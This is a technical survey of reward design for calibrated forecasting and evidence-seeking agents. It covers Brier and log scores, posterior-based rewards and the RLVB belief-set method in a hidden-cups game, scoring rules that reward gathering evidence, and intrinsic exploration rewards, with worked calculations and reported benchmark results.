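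When a question has no fixed list of outcomes, the model again chooses its own answer, and the reward for correctness matters. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares rewards for such questions and finds that accuracy plus a Brier score works better than either alone. Training on accuracy alone led to poor calibration. Training on the Brier score alone raised accuracy less, and the proposed explanation is that it gives little signal about correctness on hard questions where confidence is low. RLCR's expected reward of $p^2$ has a similar weakness. Raising the chance of a right answer from 2% to 4% adds 0.02 to the expected reward under correctness alone, but only 0.0012 under RLCR.

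In these studies, someone else has already collected the evidence. Ye and colleagues instead trained a model, GLM-4.5-Air, that searches a news archive itself and can read only articles published by the date of the forecast. It learned from 1,028 events on the prediction market Polymarket, forecasting most of them on several dates and receiving a Brier reward each time. On 230 later events, from March to May 2026, the share of forecasts whose most probable outcome happened rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. The Brier score, summed over the outcomes, rose from −0.731 to −0.626. Giving all outcomes equal probability would score −0.771. Both measures also improved on a second set of questions. The main results do not separate calibration from the rest of the Brier score, so they are weaker evidence about calibration than those of Turtel and colleagues. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on live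 events with the same kind of reward, and accuracy generally rose over eight days.

A forecaster that searches for evidence may miss useful articles or draw the wrong probabilities from those it finds. Ye and colleagues separated these problems by giving the articles that the model had found before and after training to several models that could not search. Each of them forecast slightly better from the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016 in Brier score. When both versions of GLM-4.5-Air read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 higher, so most of the improvement came from how it turned evidence into probabilities. But it also scored 0.035 higher when neither version saw any articles, so more than half of the 0.06 gain may come from better general habits, such as avoiding extreme probabilities, rather than from better use of the evidence.

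The trained model is still well behind the crowd of human forecasters and traders. Its log score is on average 0.40 below the crowd's, compared with 0.73 below before training. This means it typically gives the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd does, up from about half.

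## An agent whose hypotheses are checked against the exact posterior

Most of the rewards in the last section depend on the outcome. If someone can compute the posterior, the reward can depend instead on how well the agent's hypothesis fits the evidence. Several rewards do this, and they favour different answers.

### Four rewards for naming one hypothesis

In the cups game with the uneven prior from the first section, the object is under cups 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. The agent lifts cups 1 and 3 and finds nothing, so the posterior is 1/4 for cup 2 and 3/4 for cup 4. The agent must then name one cup, and the table gives its reward under four schemes. The truth reward is the outcome reward defined earlier. The posterior-probability reward is the posterior of the named cup, and the membership reward is 1 for any cup still in the support. The fourth reward is the logarithm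 of the posterior, with a fixed penalty of $m = 50$ for an excluded cup instead of minus infinity.

| Cup named | Truth | Posterior probability | Membership | Log posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 2 | 1 in 25% of games, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 1 | −1.39 |
| 4 | 1 in 75% of games, otherwise 0 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.29 |

As with the earlier even prior, the posterior-probability reward equals the average truth reward. This holds after every possible series of lifts, so any strategy, including one that chooses when to stop lifting, has the same expected reward under both schemes. The best strategy is therefore the same under both. If an agent trained on outcomes guesses too early, it has failed to learn that strategy, since the outcome reward does not make guessing early the better choice.

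The two rewards differ during learning. Suppose one agent names cup 2 and another names cup 4 on the same evidence. In a quarter of games, the truth reward gives the first agent a higher reward even though it made the worse choice. The posterior-probability reward gives the second agent 0.5 more every time. Given the evidence, the truth reward for either cup has a variance of 0.19, while the posterior-probability reward has none.

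A similar difference appears when a model learns by imitation. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model trained on the outputs of an optimal Bayesian model with one trained on the true answers. The first model's behavior was nearly Bayesian, and the second's was less so. A true answer is a single draw from the posterior, so the second model had to infer the probabilities from many draws. When the researchers swapped the two models' internal beliefs, part of the first model's advantage transferred to the second.

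The membership reward is the same whether the agent names cup 2 or cup 4. The agent also gets the full reward for naming any cup before the first lift, because no cup has been ruled out yet. An agent that maximises this reward has no reason to look under any cup.

The reward does not determine which of the tied hypotheses a trained agent will name, but the agent will probably not name them equally often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that policies often settle on a few of several equally rewarded options. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the effect in small models rewarded for any valid output. Across eight starting models, 99.6% of outputs were valid at the strongest reward setting, but average entropy was only 0.23, which is close to always giving the same output.

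### Naming the likeliest hypothesis or sampling from the posterior

An agent that maximises either posterior probability or log posterior always names cup 4, because the logarithm changes the gaps between the rewards but not their order. For some purposes a designer would rather have the agent name cup 2 a quarter of the time and cup 4 three quarters of the time, so that its answers over many runs reveal the posterior. Such an agent is right in only 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of games, compared with 75% for one that always names cup 4.

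One way to get this behaviour is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for varying its answers. Let $b_i$ be the posterior of hypothesis $i$ and $\pi_i$ the probability that the agent names it. With equal weights on log posterior and entropy, the total is

$$\sum_i \pi_i \ln b_i - \sum_i \pi_i \ln \pi_i = -\sum_i \pi_i \ln\frac{\pi_i}{b_i}$$

The right-hand side is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi$ to $b$. The right-hand side is zero when $\pi = b$ and negative otherwise, so the best policy is to sample from the posterior. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same identity, with a reference policy in place of the posterior.

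If the entropy bonus has weight $\beta$ instead of 1, the best probabilities are proportional to $b_i^{1/\beta}$. The agent names cup 4 in 90% of games at $\beta = 0.5$ and in 63% at $\beta = 2$. The logarithm matters here. The next table shows the best policy for each reward when the bonus has weight 1.

| Reward | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth or posterior probability | 18.5% | 23.8% | 18.5% | 39.2% |
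| Membership | 13.4% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 36.6% |
| Log posterior, $m = 50$ | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% |

With the first two rewards, naming an empty cup lowers the reward by at most 1, and the entropy bonus makes up for that loss. A large $m$ prevents this, but if $m$ were 3, the agent would still name each empty cup about 4.5% of the time.

Many training methods penalise the agent for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually the model before training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that under the optimal policy, the probability of an answer $y$ is then proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. If $\pi_0$ is the prior, $R$ is the log-likelihood and $\beta = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. But many training runs periodically replace the reference with the latest version of the model, so the reward's effect compounds and the agent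 ends up naming the most likely hypothesis. Starting from an even choice among the cups, with log posterior as the reward, the agent names cup 4 in 75% of games after one full round, 90% after two and 96% after three.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are sampling methods. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) describes a training objective that makes a model produce each object with a probability approximately proportional to its reward. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026), these methods are essentially reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. They do not require computing the posterior. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a language model to fill in a hidden stretch of text $Z$ between a given beginning and end, and the reward is the probability of the whole text. This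 reward is proportional to the posterior of $Z$, so the trained model samples from the posterior without anyone adding up the probabilities of all possible fillings.

These results describe the optimum, which training may not reach. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites earlier findings that an entropy bonus does not stop a model from settling on one answer once the model is confident in it. A model can easily try every answer when there are four cups, but when the answers are long texts it may never produce some of the good ones, and the bonus has no effect on answers the model never tries.

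### Stating a set of possible answers

An agent that names only one hypothesis per game can't show how much it still doesn't know. Sin and colleagues therefore have their agent write down a set of possible hypotheses, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4", before each action, which is either lifting a cup or answering. They call their method reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB). Its main version rewards only the action, while a variant also rewards the stated set. The variant's reward has three parts, $S$, $W$ and $S_{\text{dec}}$.

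The first part, $S$, is a log score. It treats the stated set $B$ as a forecast that gives equal probability to each of its members, and it replaces the logarithm with $-m$ for any answer outside the set. Averaged over the posterior $b$, this gives

$$S = -\,b(B)\ln|B| \;-\; m\,\big(1-b(B)\big)$$

where $b(B)$ is the posterior probability that the answer is in the set and $|B|$ is the number of answers in it. The second part charges for answers that the evidence has ruled out. If $B^*$ is the support of the posterior,

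$$W = -\,m\,\frac{|B \setminus B^*|}{|B|}$$

where the numerator contains the number of excluded answers in the set. For a set with one member, these are two of the earlier rewards in different units. $S$ becomes $-m$ times the probability that the answer is wrong, which is a rescaled posterior-probability reward. $W$ becomes 0 for a possible answer and $-m$ for an excluded one, which is a rescaled membership reward.

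In Sin and colleagues' example, each cup is equally likely to hold the object at first, so once cups 1 and 3 are ruled out, cups 2 and 4 each have a posterior probability of 1/2. With $m = 50$, five possible sets score as follows.

| Set stated | $S$ | $W$ | $S + W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 (exact) | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 4 | −25.00 | 0 | −25.00 |
| 1, 2, 4 | −1.10 | −16.67 | −17.77 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.39 | −25.00 | −26.39 |
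| 1, 3 | −50.00 | −50.00 | −100.00 |

On $W$ alone, the lone guess of cup 4 ties with the exact set, because $W$ doesn't penalize a set for leaving out possible answers. On $S$ alone, the exact set is best, but naming all four cups adds only 0.69 to the penalty, while the lone guess adds over 24. An agent that is certain of what it has seen will still state the exact set, but one that may have misread something will hedge by naming extra cups.

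Suppose the agent knows that cup 3 is empty but isn't sure whether it has lifted cup 1. If it hasn't, cups 1, 2 and 4 each have a posterior of 1/3. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that it hasn't lifted cup 1. Under $S$ alone, the agent does best to include cup 1 whenever $p$ is above 2.5%, so it keeps the cup even when it is 97% sure it has ruled it out. With $W$ added, the threshold is about 52%. Leaving out a possible cup and keeping an excluded one now lower the reward by about the same amount, so the agent includes cup 1 roughly when it thinks the cup is more likely to be possible than excluded.

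### When it pays to leave out a possible answer

With an uneven posterior, the set with the highest score can be smaller than the support. Say that two answers remain and the less likely one has a posterior of $\delta$. A set with both scores $-\ln 2$. A set with only the likelier one scores $-m\delta$, because its log score is 0 when it is right and $-m$ when it is wrong. $W$ is zero for both sets, since neither answer is excluded. Leaving out the less likely answer therefore pays if

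$$\delta < \frac{\ln 2}{m}$$

which is 1.4% for $m = 50$. When the set already has $n$ answers and the doubtful one is the only other possibility, the same comparison gives a threshold of $\ln(1+1/n)/(m-\ln n)$. That is 0.8% for two other answers and 0.6% for three.

The penalty $m$ thus sets the posterior probability below which the agent would drop an answer, which is 14% at $m = 5$ and 0.14% at $m = 500$. If $m$ is too small, the reward favours guessing. With two equally likely cups and $m = 1$, a lone guess scores −0.5 and the exact set scores −0.69. Sin and colleagues show that the exact set is best for any even posterior if $m$ exceeds $1 + \ln K$, where $K$ is the number of answers in the game. For four cups this bound is 2.4, far below the value they use.

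### Scoring the decision

The third part, $S_{\text{dec}}$, depends on what the stated set would lead the agent to do. Actions are judged by a program that Sin and colleagues call the teacher, which has the exact posterior and values each action by looking ahead. It values an answer at the logarithm of its chance of being right, with a discount of 2% for each step taken. In the example, answering now is worth $\ln 0.5 = -0.693$. Lifting cup 2 or cup 4 shows where the object is, so the agent can answer with certainty one step later, which is worth $\ln 0.98 = -0.020$.

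The teacher then gives actions with lower values much lower probabilities. It divides the difference of 0.673 by a temperature of 0.1 to get 6.73, so its odds of answering are $e^{-6.73}$, or about 0.0012. It splits this equally between the two cups. The reward for answering with cup 4 is the logarithm of that cup's share, which is −7.42. The reward for a lift is almost exactly 0. These rewards are the same wherever the object is.

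The teacher ranks plans by the expected logarithm of the chance of being right, so it avoids risks that would be acceptable under the outcome reward. For example, if one plan always ends with a 50% chance of a right answer, and another is equally likely to end with a 90% or a 10% chance, the expected outcome reward is 0.5 for both. The expected logarithm is −0.69 for the first plan and −1.20 for the second, so the teacher chooses the first.

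To compute $S_{\text{dec}}$, the trainer asks what the teacher would do if the stated set were the truth about what is possible, and then scores that action under the real posterior. "Cups 2, 4" and "all" both imply another lift, which scores 0. "Cup 4" implies answering, which scores −7.42. This is a proper score but not a strictly proper one, because sets that lead to the same action tie. A small weight on $S + W$ breaks the ties, so the whole belief term is

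$$S_{\text{dec}} + 0.1\,(S + W)$$

The next table covers the four turns published by Sin and colleagues, using the weight of 0.1 and the penalty of 50 from their supplement. The last column gives the average reward from a judge who knows where the object is and scores the share of the set that is true.

| Set stated | Action | Belief term | Action term | Total | Share true, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
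| 2, 4 | lift 2 | 0 − 0.07 = −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 1/2 |
| all | lift 2 | 0 − 2.64 = −2.64 | 0.00 | −2.64 | 1/4 |
| 2, 4 | answer 4 | 0 − 0.07 = −0.07 | −7.42 | −7.49 | 1/2 |
| 4 | answer 4 | −7.42 − 2.50 = −9.92 | −7.42 | −17.34 | 1/2 |

The judge gives the exact set and the lone guess the same average score, so knowing the truth does not help it reward an agent for saying that it is unsure. With the uneven posterior of 1/4 and 3/4, the judge would favour the lone guess of cup 4, by an average score of 3/4 to 1/2.

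### What rewarding the actions did

Sin and colleagues trained three open vision-language models, each with about 4 or 8 billion parameters, on seven small games called HiddenGames. These include the cups, MineSweeper and finding which button lights which lamp. They tested the models on new games of the same kind and on two other benchmarks. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a hidden picture for up to 35 moves and then says which of eight or ten candidates the picture is. RoboQuest has search and inspection tasks in a simulated kitchen, where nobody can compute the exact posterior. The table gives the percentage of games in which the agent succeeded, averaged over the three models.

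| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| None, but the model states a set before acting | 28.8 | 20.9 | 38.4 |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| Outcome reward plus a judge who knows the answer | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 |
| RLVB, rewarding actions only | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 |

RLVB improved on the untrained model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1 percentage points on average. About 4 of those points come just from having the model state a set, which helps even without training. With GRPO, the outcome reward lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on average, while the reward from a judge, another language model, raised it by 7.9 points.

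The 18-point gap between RLVB and GRPO overstates what the posterior contributes. RLVB compares several turns at the same point in a game, while GRPO compares whole games, and in 19 to 53% of GRPO's groups no game succeeded, so those groups provided no training signal. RLVB's teacher also looks ahead, and the teacher's moves replace some of the agent's during training, which exposes the agent to situations it would not reach alone. A fairer test would compare turns at the same point in a game but score them by eventual success. The gap is still much larger than the differences of up to 4 points that Sin and colleagues saw between repeated runs.

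The trained agent succeeds by answering later. The untrained models gave 76 to 87% of their answers when no answer had a posterior of at least 95% or, on RoboQuest, before they had seen what the task required. RLVB lowered that share to 44 to 46%. When the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own set of possible answers still had several in it, untrained models that stated a set answered anyway on 3 to 68% of turns, compared with at most 2.2% for the trained ones. Given the same amount of evidence, the agent's answers were no more accurate than before training, and on HiddenGames they were less accurate.

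Part of the reason is that the agent now finds evidence that it sometimes misreads. In one game, it lifts four cups in turn and uncovers the orange cylinder it is looking for under the fourth. It mistakes the cylinder for a yellow one, writes that only cup 5 is possible, and answers with cup 5. The share of all games in which the agent had sufficient evidence but answered wrongly rose from 2–4% to 10–15%.

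The teacher's penalties for delay are also small. A step that brings no evidence has a penalty of about 0.2 in most tasks, compared with 7.42 for the early answer in the cups example. The trained models ended 19% of HiddenGames episodes without an answer, up from 7% before training, and almost all of these episodes were in MineSweeper.

### What rewarding the stated set did

Sin and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with different parts of the reward to see which part matters. All the trained versions in the next table used the same small number of situations per training phase. With four times as many situations, the version rewarded only for its actions reached 36.2, 28.7 and 61.2%.

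| What the reward scores | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, states a set | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| Action only | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| Action and set | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |
| Set only | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |

Rewarding the set alone gave no improvement on HiddenGames and made the model worse on the other two. The cups scores suggest that this is because the belief term doesn't depend on what the agent does next. An agent that writes "cups 2, 4" gets −0.07 from that term whether it then lifts a cup or answers, so it can state its belief perfectly and ignore it when choosing what to do, as the untrained models already did.

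Adding the set to the action reward did not raise accuracy for any of the three models, but it changed the percentage of turns on which the stated set was exact, as the next table shows.

| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | Action only | Action and set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | HiddenGames | 46.8 | 41.0 | 56.9 |
| | Pro-Worlds | 77.1 | 69.3 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HiddenGames | 48.4 | 45.5 | 69.9 |
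| | Pro-Worlds | 75.7 | 70.8 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | HiddenGames | 47.8 | 60.3 | 53.3 |
| | Pro-Worlds | 82.4 | 75.0 | 76.4 |

On HiddenGames, rewarding the set made it exact far more often for the two Qwen3-VL models but less often for Qwen3.5-4B. Qwen3.5-4B's high percentage under the action reward partly reflects better formatting, since nearly 30% of its lines were unreadable before training and almost none were afterwards. The percentages also cover different situations, because an agent that plays longer meets harder ones. In situations that all versions reached and where several answers were still possible, every model's sets were exact more often after training with the action reward alone than before training, on both benchmarks.

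More exact sets did not lead to better decisions. When its set had one member, the Qwen3-VL-4B model trained on both parts answered on 98% of HiddenGames turns where the evidence also left one answer, and on 95% of turns where the evidence still allowed several. The model trained on actions alone answered on 66% and 32%, respectively. It often tested the cup it had named before committing to it. $S_{\text{dec}}$ may have discouraged this check, because it ties a one-member set to an immediate answer.

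### Noise, wrong priors and the need for a simulator

In all the training games, an observation either rules an answer out or leaves its relative probability unchanged. $W$ depends on this. With the unreliable lifts from the first section, which miss the object 10% of the time, an empty lift excludes nothing, so $W$ is zero for every set and only $S$ can prevent hedging. After one empty lift each of cups 1 and 3, "all" scores −1.39 and "cups 2, 4" scores −5.18, even though cups 2 and 4 have a combined posterior of 91%. Dropping cup 1 improves the score only after a second empty lift of that cup brings its posterior down to 0.5%.

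It seems better to have the agent state a probability $r_i$ for each answer and to reward it with $\sum_i b_i \ln r_i$, its expected log score under the exact posterior. Excluding answers whose posterior falls below some cutoff would make the reward depend on an arbitrary choice. The log score is strictly proper whether or not the evidence is noisy, and it needs no separate penalty for excluded answers. It would also distinguish a posterior of 1/2 and 1/2 from one of 1/4 and 3/4, which a set cannot do, as Sin and colleagues acknowledge. The action term needs less change because it already uses the probabilities.

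A wrong prior is a more serious problem for any posterior reward. Suppose the trainer assumes that the object is equally likely to be under each cup, while the true frequencies are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. After cups 1 and 3 are lifted and found empty, the posterior-probability reward is 1/2 for both cup 2 and cup 4, so the agent never learns to prefer cup 4. With the truth reward, it would learn that cup 4 is right three times as often. If the trainer swaps the frequencies of cups 2 and 4, the posterior reward trains the agent to name cup 2, which is right only a quarter of the time. Rewards based on outcomes would correct such mistakes, though slowly and with a lot of noise, while a posterior computed from the wrong model repeats them in every game.

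In a simulator, the designer sets the prior, so it is correct, but calculating the exact posterior can still take a lot of computation. A MineSweeper board of 36 cells with six mines has 1,947,792 possible arrangements, and the number of updates needed to look two steps ahead grows with the square of the number of actions times the number of possible observations. For tasks with unknown or open-ended rules, someone has to estimate the posterior, and the reward is then guaranteed to follow the evidence only as closely as the estimate does.

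The simulator is needed only for training. The models' largest average gain, 24.6 points, was on RoboQuest, where they had no exact posterior to learn from. In the small games they learned mainly when to stop looking, and this seems to carry over to tasks whose rules nobody has written down. It helped less where evidence was hard to find. On Pro-Worlds, where only about one move in twenty added any evidence, the trained models succeeded in 30% of games, while the teacher, which had the exact posterior, succeeded in all of them.

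## Agents paid to gather evidence

A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report honestly even if she has gathered no evidence. Free evidence never lowers her expected score, but most evidence takes time or money. She stops gathering it when the next piece would raise her expected score by too little to justify the time or money, so the scoring rule determines when she stops.

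### What one more observation is worth

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies a forecaster who must state the probability that a coin will land heads tomorrow. She starts out considering every chance of heads between 0 and 1 equally plausible, and today she can flip the coin as often as she likes at a cost of $c$ per flip. After $n$ flips with $k$ heads, her probability of heads is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which is 1/2 before any flips and 2/3 after one flip that lands heads.

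Let $q$ be her current probability. Heads on the next flip would raise it by $(1-q)/(n+3)$ and tails would lower it by $q/(n+3)$. On average these changes cancel, and their variance is $q(1-q)/(n+3)^2$. Her expected score is $G(q)$, the convex curve that defines the scoring rule. If $G$ were straight, the gains and losses would cancel too and the flip would be worthless. Because it bends upwards, the flip raises her expected score by about half the variance times the second derivative:

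$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{q(1-q)\,G''(q)}{2n^2}$$

Under the Brier score, where $G''$ is 2 everywhere, the first flip is worth 0.028 and the second 0.014. After 100 flips of a roughly fair coin, another is worth only about 0.00002. She stops when the gain falls below $c$. If $p$ is the true chance of heads, that happens after about

$$n \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,G''(p)}{2c}}$$

flips. Her error shrinks with the square root of $n$, and $n$ grows only with the square root of $1/c$. To halve her error, flips would have to be sixteen times cheaper.

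A client can always get more flips by paying more, so Neyman and colleagues put all scoring rules on one scale. A forecaster who never flips expects 0, and one who knows the coin exactly expects 1 on average over all coins. They prove that, for small $c$, the average error is then proportional to an index that depends only on the curvature:

$$\text{Ind} = \int_0^1 \left(\frac{x(1-x)}{G''(x)}\right)^{1/4} dx$$

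The table gives the index for five rules. The other columns show what the formulas give for a flip that costs 1/10,000. These values are approximate and become exact only as the cost goes to zero.

| Rule | Index | Flips, coin at 50% | Flips, coin at 5% | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for average error | 0.253 | 123 | 286 | 0.0240 |
| Log | 0.260 | 161 | 161 | 0.0247 |
| Brier | 0.279 | 173 | 75 | 0.0265 |
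| Spherical | 0.296 | 184 | 51 | 0.0281 |
| Best for the largest errors | 0.311 | 183 | 35 | 0.0295 |

The rule that minimizes average error has $G''(x)$ proportional to $x^{1/5}(1-x)^{-7/5}$ above one half, and the mirror image below. Most of its curvature is near 0 and 1, where it adds little to the client's average payment. For example, curvature at 90% raises the payment only for coins more lopsided than that.

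A client who fears large errors wants the reverse. As she penalises higher powers of the error, the best rule approaches one with $G''$ proportional to $x(1-x)$, which pays for the most flips when the coin's bias is hardest to estimate. The spread of the forecaster's error is then the same for every coin. Under this rule, a forecaster who gave probability $p$ to what happened receives $\tfrac59(48p^4 - 128p^3 + 96p^2 - 11)$.

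The log score's average error is about 3% above the minimum, and the Brier score's is about 11% above. These differences are modest, but error depends on the fourth root of the cost of a flip, so replacing the Brier score with the best rule reduces error as much as cutting that cost by a third.

### Evidence that comes in one piece

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) looks for the proper score that gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to gather evidence when she can either do the work or not, as when a doctor decides whether to order a test. It keeps every score between 0 and 1 and maximises the difference in expected score between a forecaster who has done the work and one who just reports the prior. For a yes-or-no question, the best $G$ is V-shaped with its tip at the prior, so all its curvature is at the belief the forecaster holds when she decides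 whether to do the work.

The earlier example was a test for a disease with a prior of 0.1, which comes up positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 20% of those who don't. The best rule amounts to offering the forecaster a choice of two bets. A bet on disease pays 1 if the patient is ill, and a bet on health pays 1/9 if the patient is well. Without the test, each bet is worth 0.1 on average. After a positive result, the bet on disease is worth 0.33, and after a negative one, the bet on health is worth 0.11. Weighted by the probability of each result, these average 0.17, so the test is worth 0.07 to the forecaster.

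The same test is worth only 0.02 under the Brier score. It is worth nothing under the zero-one score, because even after a positive result the patient is more likely well than ill, so the forecaster would name "well" whatever the result. If the test costs the forecaster 0.05, she will run it only under the two-bet rule.

The Brier score does worst when evidence moves belief only a little. If the work would take a forecaster from 50% to either 45% or 55%, it raises their expected reward by 0.05 under the best rule but by only 0.0025 under the Brier score. In general, when the gain is $v$ under the best rule, it can be as small as $v^2$ under the Brier score. Li and colleagues prove that no bounded rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee a gain of more than $32v^2$. A client who knows the prior can avoid this limit without knowing how informative the test is.

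The V-shaped rule reveals only whether the forecaster's belief is above or below the prior, though mixing in a little of a strictly proper score fixes this while barely weakening the incentive. The rule also suits the coin-flipper badly. After seven heads in eight flips, her belief is at 80%, and one more flip can't move it back across the V's tip at 50%, so that flip by itself adds nothing to her expected reward. The V's concentrated curvature rewards one decisive piece of work, so a rule meant to reward many small ones needs its curvature spread out.

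Li and colleagues arrived at the problem through peer grading, in which students mark each other's work against a list of criteria and teachers score the marks. The obvious scheme adds up a score for each criterion. Suppose there are ten criteria, each satisfied half the time, and a careful reading has a 10% chance of settling each one. If the total score can't exceed 1, reading carefully raises the expected total by 0.05. Scoring the student only on the criterion she is surest about increases this gain to 0.33, because a careful reading settles at least one criterion 65% of the time. For any distribution of beliefs, a suitable rule of this kind achieves at least an eighth of the greatest possible incentive, while adding up separate scores can fall short by a factor that grows with the number of criteria. When the criteria are a list of common mistakes, the rule rewards students most for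 spotting the rarer ones.

When a search goes on for weeks, the client might also want to reward the timing of a report. In *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, Li and Libgober (2023) consider an analyst who looks through a company's accounts for warning signs, while the client sees neither her effort nor her findings. Raising the reward over time to keep her working would backfire, since she could idle and later claim to have searched. Rewarding a single report at the end gets as much searching out of her as any schedule of payments if finding nothing leaves her belief unchanged, if a finding settles the question, or if findings can only point one way. If findings are inconclusive and can point either way, and her belief also changes while she finds nothing, rewards that change over time can sometimes keep her searching longer.

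### Rewards for each change of belief

All these payments wait for the outcome. Rewards computed from the agent's own beliefs do not, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* compares four that pay for each change of belief. Call each possible way the environment might work a world, and suppose an observation moves the agent's probabilities over the worlds from $q$ to $p$. The rewards are

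$$\begin{aligned}
\text{information gain:}&\quad \textstyle\sum_i p_i \log_2 (p_i/q_i)\\
\text{Brier gain:}&\quad \textstyle\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2\\
\text{Hellinger movement:}&\quad \textstyle\sum_i (\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i})^2\\
\text{absolute movement:}&\quad \textstyle\sum_i |p_i - q_i|
\end{aligned}$$

The first is the reward for a single observation. Its average over the observations the agent might make is the expected fall in entropy, which Dennis Lindley used in 1956 to measure how informative an experiment is.

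The four can give different answers about which of two agents has learned more. Suppose an agent is in one of sixteen equally likely worlds, each a string of four bits, and can take only one of two actions. One action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals the first three, one at a time, and leaves the fourth unknown forever.

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in sequence |
|---|---|---|
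| Information gain | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.06 + 0.13 + 0.25 = 0.44 |
| Hellinger movement | 1.50 | 0.59 + 0.59 + 0.59 = 1.76 |
| Absolute movement | 1.88 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.00 |

Under the last two rewards, the agent chooses to learn less because the reward for each step is limited. With absolute movement, learning one bit rules out worlds holding half the probability, which moves to the surviving worlds. The probabilities fall by 1/2 in total and rise by 1/2, so the reward is 1. A single step can't remove more than all the probability, so its reward can't exceed 2. The agent can earn more by learning over several steps, and the same four bits would earn 4.00 if they came one at a time. Discounting later rewards weakens the agent's preference but reverses it only if the discount is steep. Under absolute movement, the agent still prefers the three bits as long as each step's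 reward is weighted at least 57% as much as the previous step's. Under Hellinger movement, the threshold is 85%.

Information gain and Brier gain avoid this because their expected values telescope. Under Bayes' rule the posterior equals the prior on average, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2 = \mathbb{E}\sum_i p_i^2 - \sum_i q_i^2$$

Each step's expected reward is the rise in the sum of squared probabilities. Over several steps the intermediate values cancel, as they do for traders in a market scoring rule, so the total expected reward is the final value minus the first. In the example, the sum starts at 1/16 and ends at 1 for the agent that learns everything and at 1/2 for the other, whatever steps they take. For information gain, the corresponding quantity is negative entropy. Both quantities are the convex curve $G$ of a strictly proper score, extended to many outcomes, so the agent's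 expected reward is the improvement in the score it would expect as an honest forecaster.

The cancellation depends on the agent updating correctly. If an agent's probability for one of two hypotheses swings between 50% and 90% with no new evidence, it earns a Brier gain of 0.32 on every swing. If the agent were paid for the actual fall in entropy, the payments for these swings would cancel along every path, but an agent that became falsely certain would earn the full reward, as in the cups game.

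Hellinger and absolute movement come from a 2013 paper by Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter on knowledge-seeking agents, whose goal is to learn about their environment. According to *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, they proved that, under certain conditions, such an agent learns to predict what would follow from any course of action still open to it. The sixteen-world example is consistent with this result. Once the agent has chosen the three bits, no later action reveals the fourth, so it predicts every future it can still reach. The proof doesn't cover the opportunity the agent lost at the start.

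### Surprise is not evidence

Orseau and his co-authors also noticed that some rewards draw an agent towards noise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* gives a precise example. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent switches the machine on, it must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. Play mode doesn't reveal this, but the display stays on and shows a digit and a random colour after each button press. The agent knows the rule behind the display from the start, and it can hear the alarm in both modes.

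An agent that inspects misses only the display, which it could imitate by following the known rule and tossing a coin for the colours. The playing agent can't work out the answer it missed by not inspecting, because an alarm that has been silent so far might never ring or might ring later.

Suppose the agent is rewarded for surprise, measured as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to each observation. The first observation is equally surprising in both modes. After that, each colour shown on the live display adds one bit of surprise, while the blank display adds none. Every policy that maximises this reward skips the inspection, however patient the agent is. A bonus for rarely seen observations has the same effect over any period of 64 steps or more. So does empowerment, a reward for how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes, because only the live display responds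 to the buttons.

With any of the four rewards for changes of belief, the agent chooses inspection here, at any discount rate. A random colour is equally probable in every world, so seeing one doesn't change the posterior and earns no reward. Hellinger and absolute movement therefore solve the problem of noise, even though they fail with the sixteen worlds.

Without discounting, the alarm is a problem for the other two. Suppose the prior gives probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 to one that rings at the second, and so on. An agent that skips the inspection and hears nothing ten times gives a later alarm a probability of about 0.1%. Its uncertainty approaches zero as it waits, so its total information gain is 2 bits. An inspecting agent gains the same total, even though it is the only one of the two that ever knows about an alarm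 that is still far off.

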